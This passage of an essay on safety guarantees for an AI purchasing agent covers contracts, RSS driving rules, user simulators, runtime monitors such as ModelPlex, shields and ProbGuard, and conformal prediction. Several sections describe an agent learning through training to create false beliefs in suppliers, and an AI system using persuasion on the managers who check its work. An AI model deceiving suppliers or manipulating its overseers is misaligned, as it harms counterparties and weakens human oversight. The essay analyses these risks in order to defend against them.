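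### Using contracts instead of predictions

These difficulties are a strong objection to any guarantee that depends on predicting web pages, but many guarantees don't. The spending counter works whatever a website sends, just as LionsOS protects the rest of the system whatever a driver does. In both cases, engineers allow for the worst possible behavior on the other side of a boundary and control what can cross it.

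Guarantees about more than the agent's own actions usually need some cooperation from the website, but a narrow promise may be enough. Suppose the agent orders a £400 compressor and the connection fails before a reply arrives. As with the email about the cold store, the agent can't tell whether the network lost the order, or the supplier accepted it and the network lost the reply. If the agent orders again, the company may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the compressor may never arrive.

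The company can solve this problem by agreeing on a contract with the supplier. The agent gives each order its own number, and the supplier promises to charge at most once for each number. If no reply arrives, the agent sends the order again with the same number. Every copy of the order has that number, so the company pays for it at most once, even if the network loses, delays or duplicates messages. The proof needs no model of the network and assumes only that the supplier's server charges at most once for each number.

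To prove that the order eventually goes through, we would also have to assume that a copy reaches the supplier, that the compressor is still available, and that the supplier accepts the order. The agent must also save the order number before it first sends the order. Otherwise, a crash could erase the number, and the agent might place the same order again under a new one. Verdi lost data through a similar mistake when it deleted its old records before safely writing the new ones.

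The company needs to state this promise explicitly, because even experts can disagree about whether a service should ignore duplicate requests, as the dispute over IronFleet shows. It can also test the promise by sending a small order twice and checking that the supplier charges for it only once. Such a test is weaker than a proof, because the supplier could change its server the next day. But testing one promise is much easier than testing a prediction of every page on the site.

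Large technology companies use a more thorough version of this method on their own software. Tan gives the example of Cedar, Amazon's language for writing access rules. Amazon wrote a formal specification of Cedar in Lean and tested the production software extensively against it. A supplier could do the same for its ordering system and publish the specification, so that its customers' agents could rely on it.

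Existing protocols can also provide useful limits. Browsers communicate with websites through HTTP. Under the HTTP standard, GET requests should only retrieve information, while POST requests can place an order or delete an account. A monitor could let the agent send GET requests freely but check every POST request. If websites follow the standard, the agent can't commit the company to a purchase just by browsing, whatever the pages contain.

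Some websites don't follow it, for example by canceling a booking when somebody opens a link. The distinction doesn't protect customer records either, since a GET request can leak them too. For claim (b), the monitor would still have to check what each request contains.

Whether a guarantee needs a model of the internet therefore depends on the claim. The company can guarantee a spending limit with no assumptions about websites, and it can rule out duplicate charges with one promise from each supplier. Guaranteeing that the agent always finds the lowest price would require much more, because the lowest price depends on every supplier's prices and stock at the moment of purchase. The company could instead prove from the script that the agent chooses the lowest quote it has received. But even that proof wouldn't show that the cheapest supplier has a compressor to sell, since a fraudulent website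 can follow HTTP and charge only once for each order.

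## Modelling people and institutions

A supplier whose website follows every protocol can still cheat, go out of business or misunderstand an email. A model of the supplier can predict how likely each response is, or it can bound what the supplier may do without giving probabilities, like the sets of permitted responses described earlier. The best-known bound of this kind comes from self-driving cars.

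### A bound on other drivers

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye propose a guarantee that a self-driving car will never cause an accident. They rule out the stronger guarantee that it will never be in one, because a car with others on all sides cannot stop them from hitting it, and it can only be sure of avoiding that position by staying in the parking lot. Their scheme, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalizes the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care not to harm others. A careful driver allows for reasonable mistakes by other drivers but not for everything they could possibly do.

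The simplest RSS rule tells a car how far to stay behind another car in the same lane. The minimum safe distance is:

> d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

or zero if this comes out negative. The rear car's speed is v₁ and the front car's is v₂. If the front car suddenly brakes, the rear car takes a time ρ (rho) to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that time, at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b₁, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most b₂. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car travels.

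Suppose both cars are moving at 30 meters per second (108 km/h), the response time is 1 second, a is 3 m/s², b₁ is 4 m/s² and b₂ is 8 m/s². The rear car travels 31.5 meters while it responds and 136.1 meters while it brakes, for a total of 167.6. The front car stops after 56.3 meters, so the rear car has to stay about 111 meters behind. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², it stops after 45 meters and the safe distance rises to about 123 meters.

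The proof that the rear car never hits the front one works by induction, like the proof for the spending counter. The cars can't collide while the gap is at least d. When the gap falls below d, the rear car must limit its acceleration for the response time and then brake at a rate of at least b₁ until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula allows for the worst case during this response, so the cars don't collide in the meantime, and the same argument then applies again. The proof needs no probabilities because it allows the driver in front to brake at any moment and for any reason.

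However, the proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b₂ and never rolls backward. The first assumption would be unnecessary if the rear car treated every car ahead as standing still, but it would then have to stay about 168 meters behind in this example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think such defensive driving would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set reasonable values for the limits, so that everyone knows what drivers may assume about each other.

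### When another driver breaks the assumption

The theorem doesn't cover the case where the rear car keeps its 111-meter gap and the front car then brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. In the worst case, the rear car hits the stationary front car at about 9.5 meters per second (34 km/h), with about 11 meters of braking left.

The rear car did everything the rule required, so under RSS it isn't responsible for the crash. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) proves that, under a similar scheme, whoever follows the policy won't be held responsible for an accident. This guarantee is closer to an action claim than to an outcome claim. A passenger would probably prefer a guarantee about crashes. Blame is also harder to assign when information takes time to reach each car, because the two cars may compute different times for when the danger began.

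Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the formula in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Intel supported the project and employed Weast, and the Intel/Mobileye test fleet used RSS, so the three researchers were unlikely to be hostile to it. They found that the formula compares only the cars' stopping positions, so it misses some collisions that happen before the cars stop. If we swap the braking rates in the example, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car gains 3.5 meters on the front car while it responds and another 6.1 before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of almost 10 meters. The original proof assumed that the front car brakes harder. Koopman and colleagues added equations to cover the missing case.

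They also point out that the rear car can't know the limits in the formula. Most cars aren't designed to brake harder than about 10 m/s², but some probably can, and a boulder that falls onto the road can stop the front car faster than any brakes. The rear car may have worn brakes or be on a patch of ice that the front car missed. For two cars traveling at 25 meters per second, Koopman and colleagues calculate safe distances from 1.4 to 727 meters, depending on how well each car can brake. A car that always kept the largest distance would be useless on a dry summer day. They therefore propose proving a separate distance for each narrow range of conditions, although the car might then misjudge which range it is in.

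*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the scheme, states that the safety proof for one vehicle assumes that the others act responsibly. Drivers usually do, if only because they don't want to crash, and friction limits what their vehicles can do. A purchasing agent, by contrast, may face fraudsters, who profit from breaking the company's assumptions. The company should therefore prefer bounds that fraudsters can't change, such as the amount of money in the account the agent uses.

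### How accurately researchers can predict people

An owner who wants to know how often suppliers will cheat, or whether they will understand an email, needs a prediction. Bounds on money help little with this, and the evidence on predicting individuals is not encouraging.

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, had 160 research teams predict six outcomes, including evictions and layoffs, for families in the Fragile Families study, which follows a group of children from birth. The teams had rich data about each family, and the organizers scored them on cases the teams hadn't seen. The best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method, so a cleverer algorithm would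 probably not have helped much. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, later interviewed 40 families to find out why such predictions fail, and they suspect that the causes apply well beyond this study.

The challenge also shows why a high accuracy figure can be worthless for rare events. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, only 6% of the families in the training data had experienced an eviction, so a model that predicted no evictions would be right about 94% of the time. Similarly, if three orders in a thousand are fraudulent, a model that trusts every supplier is right 99.7% of the time but never detects a fraud.

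Predicting people's opinions seems to be easier. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers then gave a language model what each person had said and asked it to answer other questions as that person would. The table shows how often different methods matched the participants' answers to a long-running social survey, according to the latest version of the paper.

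| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given only age, gender and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people answering again two weeks later | 79.5% |

Readers may know this project for a higher figure, which *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats. The simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants at repeating the participants' own answers. This is a ratio of two accuracies, so it doesn't mean the simulations gave the right answer 85% of the time.

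The simulations did worse in five games played for money. In one of them, the Trust Game, one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return, much as a supplier decides whether to deliver after being paid. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on average across the five games, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Simulated people tended to stay closer than real people to the choices that earn the most money. In the experiments, the same simulations ranked effects well by size but exaggerated them by a factor of about five. An owner might therefore use simulated suppliers to compare two versions of an order form, but not to estimate the rate of fraud.

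### Simulated customers

Many developers already test agents on simulated people. In the benchmark τ-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests, such as changing a flight, while a language model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, kept the agent the same but replaced the simulated customer with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers.

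The simulated customers were too cooperative, which made the agent's job easier. They gave all the relevant details at the start and rarely got annoyed. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a simulated customer who provides a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the step the task was meant to test.

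Better language models may not solve this problem. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators and found that more capable models were not reliably more realistic. When they told one model how real customers behave, some features of its messages became more lifelike, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers can make tasks either too hard or too easy, so a developer can't correct the results just by assuming that simulation is too easy. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. Its success rate with people was only 39% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Using a different model to play the customer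 changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

The simulation's errors also varied with the real customers' dialect. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation's average error was larger for the second group (20.3 points rather than 11.7). A company whose suppliers write in many kinds of English couldn't assume that one simulator represents them all.

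A coarse model can support a guarantee if it errs only by overstating the danger, but these simulators often understate it. Zhou and colleagues still think they are useful for quickly comparing agents, as long as developers check the main conclusions with people. A failure in simulation is worth investigating because it may reveal a fault that real suppliers would eventually find, but a success shows only that the agent can handle that simulator.

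### People who learn the rules

An accurate model of people may become inaccurate once a company acts on it. Suppose the company's records contain 1,000 invoices, of which ten were fraudulent, all for more than £500. The company decides that a manager must approve every payment above £500. A model fitted to the records would predict that the manager will now see every fraudulent invoice. But once fraudsters learn about the rule, they can send invoices for £490. The records contain no frauds of that size, so they can't be used to estimate how common such frauds will become.

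The economist Robert Lucas raised this problem in 1976 about the statistical models that governments used to choose economic policies. The models described how people had behaved under earlier policies. But people's behavior depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the relationships the models relied on. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies to anyone who chooses a rule by using data collected under a different rule to predict how people will respond.

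Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar argument about simulators of human drivers. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one self-driving program almost exactly. Engineers then replace that program with one that very occasionally does something odd, confusing other drivers and causing a crash. The simulator could be accurate for the old program without representing how people react to that odd behavior, so its accuracy there is no evidence that it will be accurate for the new program. The owner of the purchasing agent would face the same problem after every update to the language model.

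Institutions are also hard to model because they can change their rules. A bank that refunds mistaken payments might tighten its terms if thousands of purchasing agents started claiming refunds. People also have to interpret the rules. A bank's promise to refund "unauthorized" payments may or may not cover a payment that a company's own agent made after reading a forged invoice, and the company might not find out until it makes a claim.

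One solution is to assume that outsiders know the agent's rules and will respond in whatever way is worst for the company. The spending counter's limit holds even under this assumption. The Lucas critique is therefore a much stronger objection to predictions than to bounds. But a bound that holds under this assumption will often be loose. The counter, for example, still allows the company to lose £500 a day.

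### Agents that change people's minds

The agent can also influence the people being modelled. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. On political issues, AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

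Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But a supplier could sign a contract before the effect faded. The participants were volunteers in online studies who were talking to strangers, so experienced sales staff might be harder to persuade. Still, the results make it difficult to treat suppliers' responses as a fixed feature of the environment.

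An agent trained to get low prices might discover this influence even if nobody intended it to. If suppliers give bigger discounts when they believe a rival is about to win the order, training will favor messages that create that belief, whether or not it is true.

The experiments also suggest a partial remedy. The AI systems seemed to persuade people mainly by making many factual claims, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages of about 50 words, with human-like delays, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against the AI. A monitor could impose the same limits on the purchasing agent without any information about suppliers. The agent would then be less persuasive, but it could still match an expert debater.

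### What claim (d) requires

Claim (d), that the agent never misleads a supplier to the supplier's harm, depends on what the agent writes, what the supplier believes and what the supplier loses by acting on that belief. The company can bound what the agent writes by using a standard form and having the monitor block any price or quantity that differs from the company's records. It can also bound how much the agent asks a supplier to commit, but not what the supplier believes.

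Suppose the agent writes to two suppliers, "We expect to need about 200 units this spring," which matches the company's forecast. One supplier ignores the message, and the other hires two people to prepare for the order. To guarantee that neither is misled, the company would need to model what each one infers from the word "expect". Researchers haven't settled much simpler questions about how people respond to messages. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting findings on whether AI systems become more persuasive when they tailor messages to the reader.

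The company also can't rely on suppliers to report that the agent has misled them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). People felt they had learned a lot just as often from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. An absence of complaints would therefore be weak evidence for claim (d).

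Even with a perfect model of belief, the company would have to decide what counts as misleading. People disagree about whether a true statement is misleading if a hasty reader draws the wrong conclusion, and about whether the agent must correct a mistake it notices but didn't cause. Harm is just as hard to define. Suppose the agent mentions a cheaper offer from a rival without adding that the rival's part is inferior. The supplier cuts its price by £100 and still makes a profit of £50. It is £50 better off than if it had made no sale, but perhaps £100 worse off than if it had known the whole truth. Anyone proving claim (d) would have to choose one of these comparisons, and the supplier might reasonably prefer the other.

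Formal definitions of success can differ from people's judgments even in routine customer service. τ-bench marks a task as successful if the database ends in the right state. Zhou and colleagues found that the human customers considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed this test successful, and 33% of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful.

The company could follow RSS and promise only that the agent will write nothing that would mislead a reasonable supplier. This promise is sensible, and much of it concerns the agent's own conduct. But RSS turns reasonable behavior into numbers that a car can use in calculations, such as a braking limit of 8 m/s². Nobody has agreed on a number for how much a reasonable supplier reads into "we expect". The company would have to leave that judgment to a person, or to another language model whose judgment it can't prove correct.

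### Limiting harm without predicting anyone

People who favor guarantees can reply that businesses deal with strangers every day without modelling their minds. They use contracts, refunds and approval steps, which limit the harm from a misunderstanding whatever caused it.

The company could agree with each supplier that nothing the agent writes is an order unless it includes an order number, and that the supplier won't start work without one. It could also promise to repay up to £1,000 of any costs the agent's messages cause a supplier. A supplier who keeps to the agreement then has little to lose by misreading an email, and gets back any loss of up to £1,000. To prove this, the company has to assume only that suppliers can document their costs and that it will be able to pay, so it doesn't need a theory of what suppliers believe.

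This is a good reply, but it changes the claim. The company has guaranteed that a supplier who follows the agreement will be compensated for any loss below a certain size, not that the agent misleads nobody. The supplier who hired two people after reading a forecast might have lost £20,000 and be entitled to only £1,000, or to nothing if a court decides that it broke the agreement by starting early. A small supplier can also go bankrupt before the compensation arrives.

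Some arrangements protect one side at the other's expense. If the company pays only after delivery, it can't lose money to a supplier that never delivers, which helps with claim (c). But a supplier that makes the goods first now depends on the company to pay, so the agent's messages can harm that supplier more. A third party could hold the payment until the goods arrive. This protects both sides if the third party is honest and can tell a working compressor from a broken one.

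Approval steps also rely on people. A manager who must approve every large payment can stop a fraud that no rule would catch, but the agent may be the one explaining why the payment is necessary. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with the wrong objectives could use persuasion to influence the people who check its work. The company can reduce this risk by having the monitor show the manager the original invoice and the supplier's file, without any message from the agent. The guarantee then depends on how well one manager checks documents, which is far easier to measure than how every supplier will behave. The owner could mix forged invoices with real ones and count how many of the forgeries the manager approves.

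## Checking the model while the agent runs

An assumption about suppliers or managers may be true when the agent starts work and false a month later. The company could keep comparing what happens with what its model allows, and stop the agent at the first mismatch. Engineers have developed this method furthest for software that controls machines such as cars and trains, which obey physical laws.

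### ModelPlex

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) illustrates its version with a water tank. A controller regularly sets the flow into or out of the tank, which must never overflow. Let x be the water level in liters, m the tank's capacity in liters, f the flow in liters per second (negative when the tank drains) and ε the longest time between two decisions.

The engineers first prove that a model of the tank is safe. In the model, the level changes by exactly f liters each second, and the controller may choose any flow from −1 to (m − x)/ε. Even at the highest permitted flow, the tank is only just full when the controller makes its next decision.

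They then derive a test from the model. Suppose the sensor reads x and, t seconds later, x′. The test has to determine whether the model could have produced the second reading from the first. A theorem prover reduces this to arithmetic:

> −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x′ = x + ft, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x′ ≥ 0

The prover also shows that any two readings that pass the test fit the model, so nobody has to trust a handwritten check. The slow reasoning happens in advance, so a computer only has to put numbers into the formula while the tank is running.

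Finally, the engineers install the test with a fallback, such as closing the inlet valve. Detecting an overflow would be too late, so ModelPlex makes three checks. Before a decision takes effect, a controller monitor checks that the model permits it. A prediction monitor checks that the tank will stay safe until the next decision even if the water's behavior departs from the model by a stated amount. After the next reading, a model monitor checks that what happened is consistent with the model. If any check fails, the fallback takes over.

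Suppose the tank holds 100 liters, the level is 94 and the controller sets the flow every 10 seconds. The model permits a flow of up to 0.6 liters per second. If the valve can let in 20% more water than the controller requests, that flow could bring the level to 101.2 liters before the next reading. The prediction monitor would therefore allow only 0.5 liters per second. If the sensor can also be wrong by a liter, the limit falls to about 0.42.

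### What ModelPlex guarantees

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts in a permitted state and every pair of successive readings passes the model monitor, the tank is safe at every reading. The proof requires only that the model fit this run, not that it be right in general.

The prediction monitor has to cover the time between readings. For its guarantee to hold, the readings must come at most ε seconds apart, and sensor errors must stay within a known limit. The real tank must not depart from the model by more than the stated amount between readings, and the fallback must be safe from whatever state the tank is in when the fallback takes over. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible without a limit on the departure. The monitor can then only start the fallback as early as possible, which may be too late.

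ModelPlex therefore replaces the assumption that the model is correct with the weaker assumption that the world can't depart from it too far or too fast. This assumption is easy to defend for a water tank, because the width of the pipe limits the flow. The method has also worked for larger models, including models of cruise control, European train control and a ground robot. The safety proof for the robot took 3,350 steps, compared with 38 for the tank.

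Related work addresses some of the remaining assumptions. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors don't reveal the full state. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extend the proof to the program that runs on the machine, so safety depends only on whether the physical environment fits the model. They tested the resulting controller and monitors on robot hardware.

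A supplier has no equivalent of the pipe's width. It can deliver on time for three years and then disappear with £40,000 in an afternoon. The company can limit the damage between checks only by limiting what the agent hands over, as the spending counter does.

### Learning agents with monitors

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses ModelPlex to restrict a program that learns by trial and error. As long as the model monitor's test passes, the program may choose only actions that the controller monitor permits. The safety proof therefore applies during training as well as afterwards, provided the model is accurate.

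They tested this on a simulated car that had to follow another car by braking, accelerating or keeping its relative speed. After training, they ran the trained program from each of 12,848 starting positions where a crash was avoidable. They repeated the experiment in a simulator that broke the model's assumptions by moving the cars two units closer together with 5% probability. The table shows the results after 100,000 training steps.

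| Simulator | Monitors | Crashed | Lost the car ahead | Kept a steady distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | Yes | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | No | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Breaks the model | Yes | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Breaks the model | No | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The theorem predicts this zero, since the simulator matched the model. But the car that learned with monitors was rarely useful, because it fell too far behind in runs from 96% of the starting positions. According to the paper's text, it fell behind less often than the other car, but the paper's figures show the opposite. The program without monitors was also a weak baseline, since it crashed in runs from about 82% of the positions, hardly fewer than after 1,000 training steps.

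The low number of crashes in the third row is encouraging, but no theorem guarantees it. When the model monitor detects a mismatch, this design lets the program try any action, because the model's list of safe actions may no longer be right. A variant instead tries to return to conditions that the model describes. At the highest level of disturbance tested, the variant crashed from 34 positions and the original from 41. Trying any action is tolerable in a simulator, but a company wouldn't want its purchasing agent to experiment with payments because a supplier had done something unexpected.

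### Keeping several models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) deals with mismatches between model and environment by starting with several candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. It discards a candidate when an observation contradicts that candidate, which may make more actions available. One version of the algorithm chooses actions to rule out candidates.

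This method doesn't require anyone to know in advance which candidate model is right, but one of them must be right. There must also always be at least one action that is safe under all the remaining candidates. No such action existed in the cold store, because paying was the only safe choice in one environment and refusing was the only safe choice in the other.

Testing a model in order to discard it can also be dangerous. Suppose the candidates are the two earlier models of a supplier. In the first, the supplier is honest. In the second, it disappears with the money once an order exceeds £5,000. Small orders can't rule out the second model. A large order could, but it is unsafe under that model, so the agent isn't allowed to place it. The company stays safe but can never use the supplier for large orders, even if the supplier is honest.

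### Shields

Some actions are harmless at first but make later harm unavoidable. Suppose the company's account holds £1,000 and must never be overdrawn. A £700 direct debit is due tomorrow, and a customer might pay the company before then. If the agent pays a £400 invoice today, the account still holds £600, but tomorrow's debit will overdraw it if the customer is late. The agent can safely pay at most £300 today.

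A shield is a program that blocks actions like the £400 payment. To build one, we take a model and list every state in which the rule is already broken. We then add each state from which every available action could lead to a state on the list, and repeat until no states are left to add. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a listed state.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to use a shield with a learning agent. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, or it can check the agent's choices and replace only unsafe ones. Both methods assume that the environment is a Markov decision process and that somebody has already built a simplified model of it. The guarantee can fail if that model leaves out something the environment can do. For example, if the model omits a £50 bank fee, the shield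 may allow a £300 payment and the fee may then overdraw the account.

The results are good where such a model exists. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports that, in experiments with agents that could observe only part of their surroundings, the shielded agents never broke the safety rule and all the others broke it at least once. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model automatically, and tests it in small simulated grids where an agent has to avoid lava on a slippery floor or escape an opponent. The shield assumes the worst possible behavior from the opponent. But the tool extracts the rules from the simulator, and a company can't extract a supplier's behavior from the supplier's website in the same way.

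### Predicting what a language-model agent will do

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; originally called Pro2Guard) applies prediction to agents built on language models. The system learns its model from records of the agent at work. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. The system counts how often each combination of these facts follows another and uses the counts to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If that probability falls below a threshold, the system stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions.

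They tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model.

| Response to a predicted risk | Threshold | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
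| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most of the unsafe behavior, but the agent then completed only about a sixth as many tasks as before. Warnings preserved far more of its usefulness, but the agent could ignore them. The computing time was small, at less than 50 milliseconds per decision once the system had stored its calculations.

Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of violations 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead. The shortest warning was useless, since the calculation takes about 0.1 seconds. With a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

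None of these figures is a guarantee. The researchers learned each model from 30 runs. They calculated that certifying the household models to within 0.1 of the true probability, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Even then, the certificate wouldn't cover mistakes in the choice of facts. For example, if the expert left out whether there was water in the pot, the model would give the same risk for a full pot and an empty one.

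The model also describes the agent and its surroundings together, and the system doesn't update it while the agent runs. So the company with the purchasing agent would need new records after every change to the language model, and perhaps whenever fraudsters changed their methods.

Stopping the agent may not be safe either. If the monitor stops the household agent after it has gone outside, the stove stays on. Turning off the stove remotely would be a better fallback, but someone must have installed a remote switch beforehand.

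### Detecting a mismatch in time

Monitoring prevents harm only if it detects the mismatch early enough for the fallback to finish before the harm occurs.

A car can often meet this condition. In the earlier example, the front car braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, and the rear car, braking at 4 m/s², hit it. But sensors can measure how quickly a gap is closing, and most cars can brake harder than 4 m/s². Even if the rear car had sped up from 30 to 33 m/s during its response time, as the formula allows, braking at 4.5 m/s² would have stopped it about 4 meters short of the front car.

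For a payment, the condition depends on the bank and on how the company finds out about fraud. Suppose the bank lets the company cancel a payment within 24 hours, and the agent pays a forged invoice. If the company learns of the forgery only when the real supplier complains a month later, it is too late to cancel. But if the agent asks the supplier to confirm each payment the same afternoon, using contact details from the company's own file, it may discover the forgery in time.

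An email that contains customer records is harder to deal with, because the company can't undo the disclosure even if it notices the mistake within a second. Any effective check has to happen before the email leaves, so permission rules that need no prediction suit claim (b) better than monitoring does. The company could hold outgoing emails for an hour, but this helps only if something reveals the mistake in that time.

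Even late detection can tighten the bound on fraud in claim (c). The £500 daily limit alone allows losses of up to £182,500 a year. If the company always discovers a fraudulent payment within 21 days and then stops all payments by the agent, it can lose at most £10,500 to fraud. Cutting the delay to two days lowers the maximum loss to £1,000. These figures don't depend on how common fraud is, but they assume that no fraud goes undiscovered for longer than the stated delay.

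### Choosing assumptions that a monitor can check

ModelPlex starts with a model and derives a test from it. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) proposes starting with the system instead. An algorithm would analyze the system to find assumptions about the environment that are enough for the system to work correctly and that a monitor can check efficiently at runtime. The paper describes a method for a simplified version of the problem, in which the system plans its actions to satisfy a formal specification.

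This idea is attractive for open-world agents because nobody would have to describe the whole environment. For the purchasing agent's duplicate orders, the useful assumption is that the supplier charges at most once for each order number. The company can check this against its bank statement without knowing anything else about the supplier's server.

The monitor often can't observe the facts that matter most. For example, whether it is safe to pay a new supplier in advance depends on whether the supplier intends to deliver, and a careful fraudster can copy everything an honest supplier does until the money arrives. As with the email about the cold store, the two cases look the same, so the monitor must treat them alike. No checkable assumption separates them before the payment, so a better algorithm couldn't find one.

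I think the objection is right about intentions, but the company can sometimes arrange its purchases so that intentions matter less.

For example, the agent could split a £4,000 order into ten deliveries and pay £400 in advance for each. It stops paying as soon as a delivery fails to arrive, so a supplier that stops delivering can take at most £400. The monitor only has to check whether each delivery arrived, though somebody also has to test the parts in case some are defective. This doesn't work for an order that can't be split, such as a single compressor.

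For claim (d), the hidden fact is what a supplier believes. The agent could find out part of this by asking each supplier, before it starts work, to state what it thinks the company has ordered. If a supplier replies "200 units" to a message that was only a forecast, the agent learns of the misunderstanding in time to correct it. But if a supplier hires two people without replying, the monitor has nothing to check.

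## Using test data instead of an environment model

The company could also run the agent on many test orders, record how often something goes wrong, and claim that the agent will fail about as often in real use. The company wouldn't have to explain why suppliers behave as they do, but it would have to assume that real use resembles the tests.

### From test runs to real use

Total variation distance, the earlier measure of a model's error, also measures this resemblance. It limits how much the probability of any event, including a failure by the agent, can differ between two distributions. Therefore:

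> failure rate in deployment ≤ failure rate in tests + total variation distance between the test environments and the deployment environments

Suppose the agent completes 1,000 randomly chosen test orders without losing money to fraud. The company can be 95% confident that the failure rate under test conditions is below 0.003. But if 2% of the suppliers in real use are of a kind that the tests left out, the distance is at least 0.02, and the bound on the real failure rate is at least about 0.023. The agent might actually fail that often, because all of those suppliers might defraud it.

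We can't estimate the distance from the tests alone, since they contain only test environments. Records from real use are of limited help. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes estimating the distance as impractical unless we already know the probabilities in both distributions. For example, two collections of 1,000 supplier emails will probably have no email in common, whether they come from the same distribution or from two that never overlap. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) also says that the distance tends to be very large.

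The company may not need the full distance. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a similar bound that depends on changes in the prediction errors rather than in the raw data. But using such a bound still requires knowledge about the environment, because someone has to know which changes affect failures.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to give a guarantee about the next prediction. Suppose the agent forecasts a delivery date for each order. The company checks the forecasts for 19 completed orders that it didn't use to build the forecasting method, and finds that the worst was off by 4 days. It then claims that the next delivery will arrive within 4 days of the forecast date.

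This claim has at least a 95% chance of being true, however poor the forecasts are. The next order brings the number of errors to 20. If the sequence of the data carries no information, each of the 20 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the new one exceeds all the others is at most 1 in 20.

Statisticians call data exchangeable if every reordering is equally probable. Deliveries that get slower each month aren't exchangeable, because the most recent one is the most likely to be the slowest. The 95% is also an average across all suppliers' orders. If one supplier handles 5% of the orders, the claim could be false for every order from that supplier.

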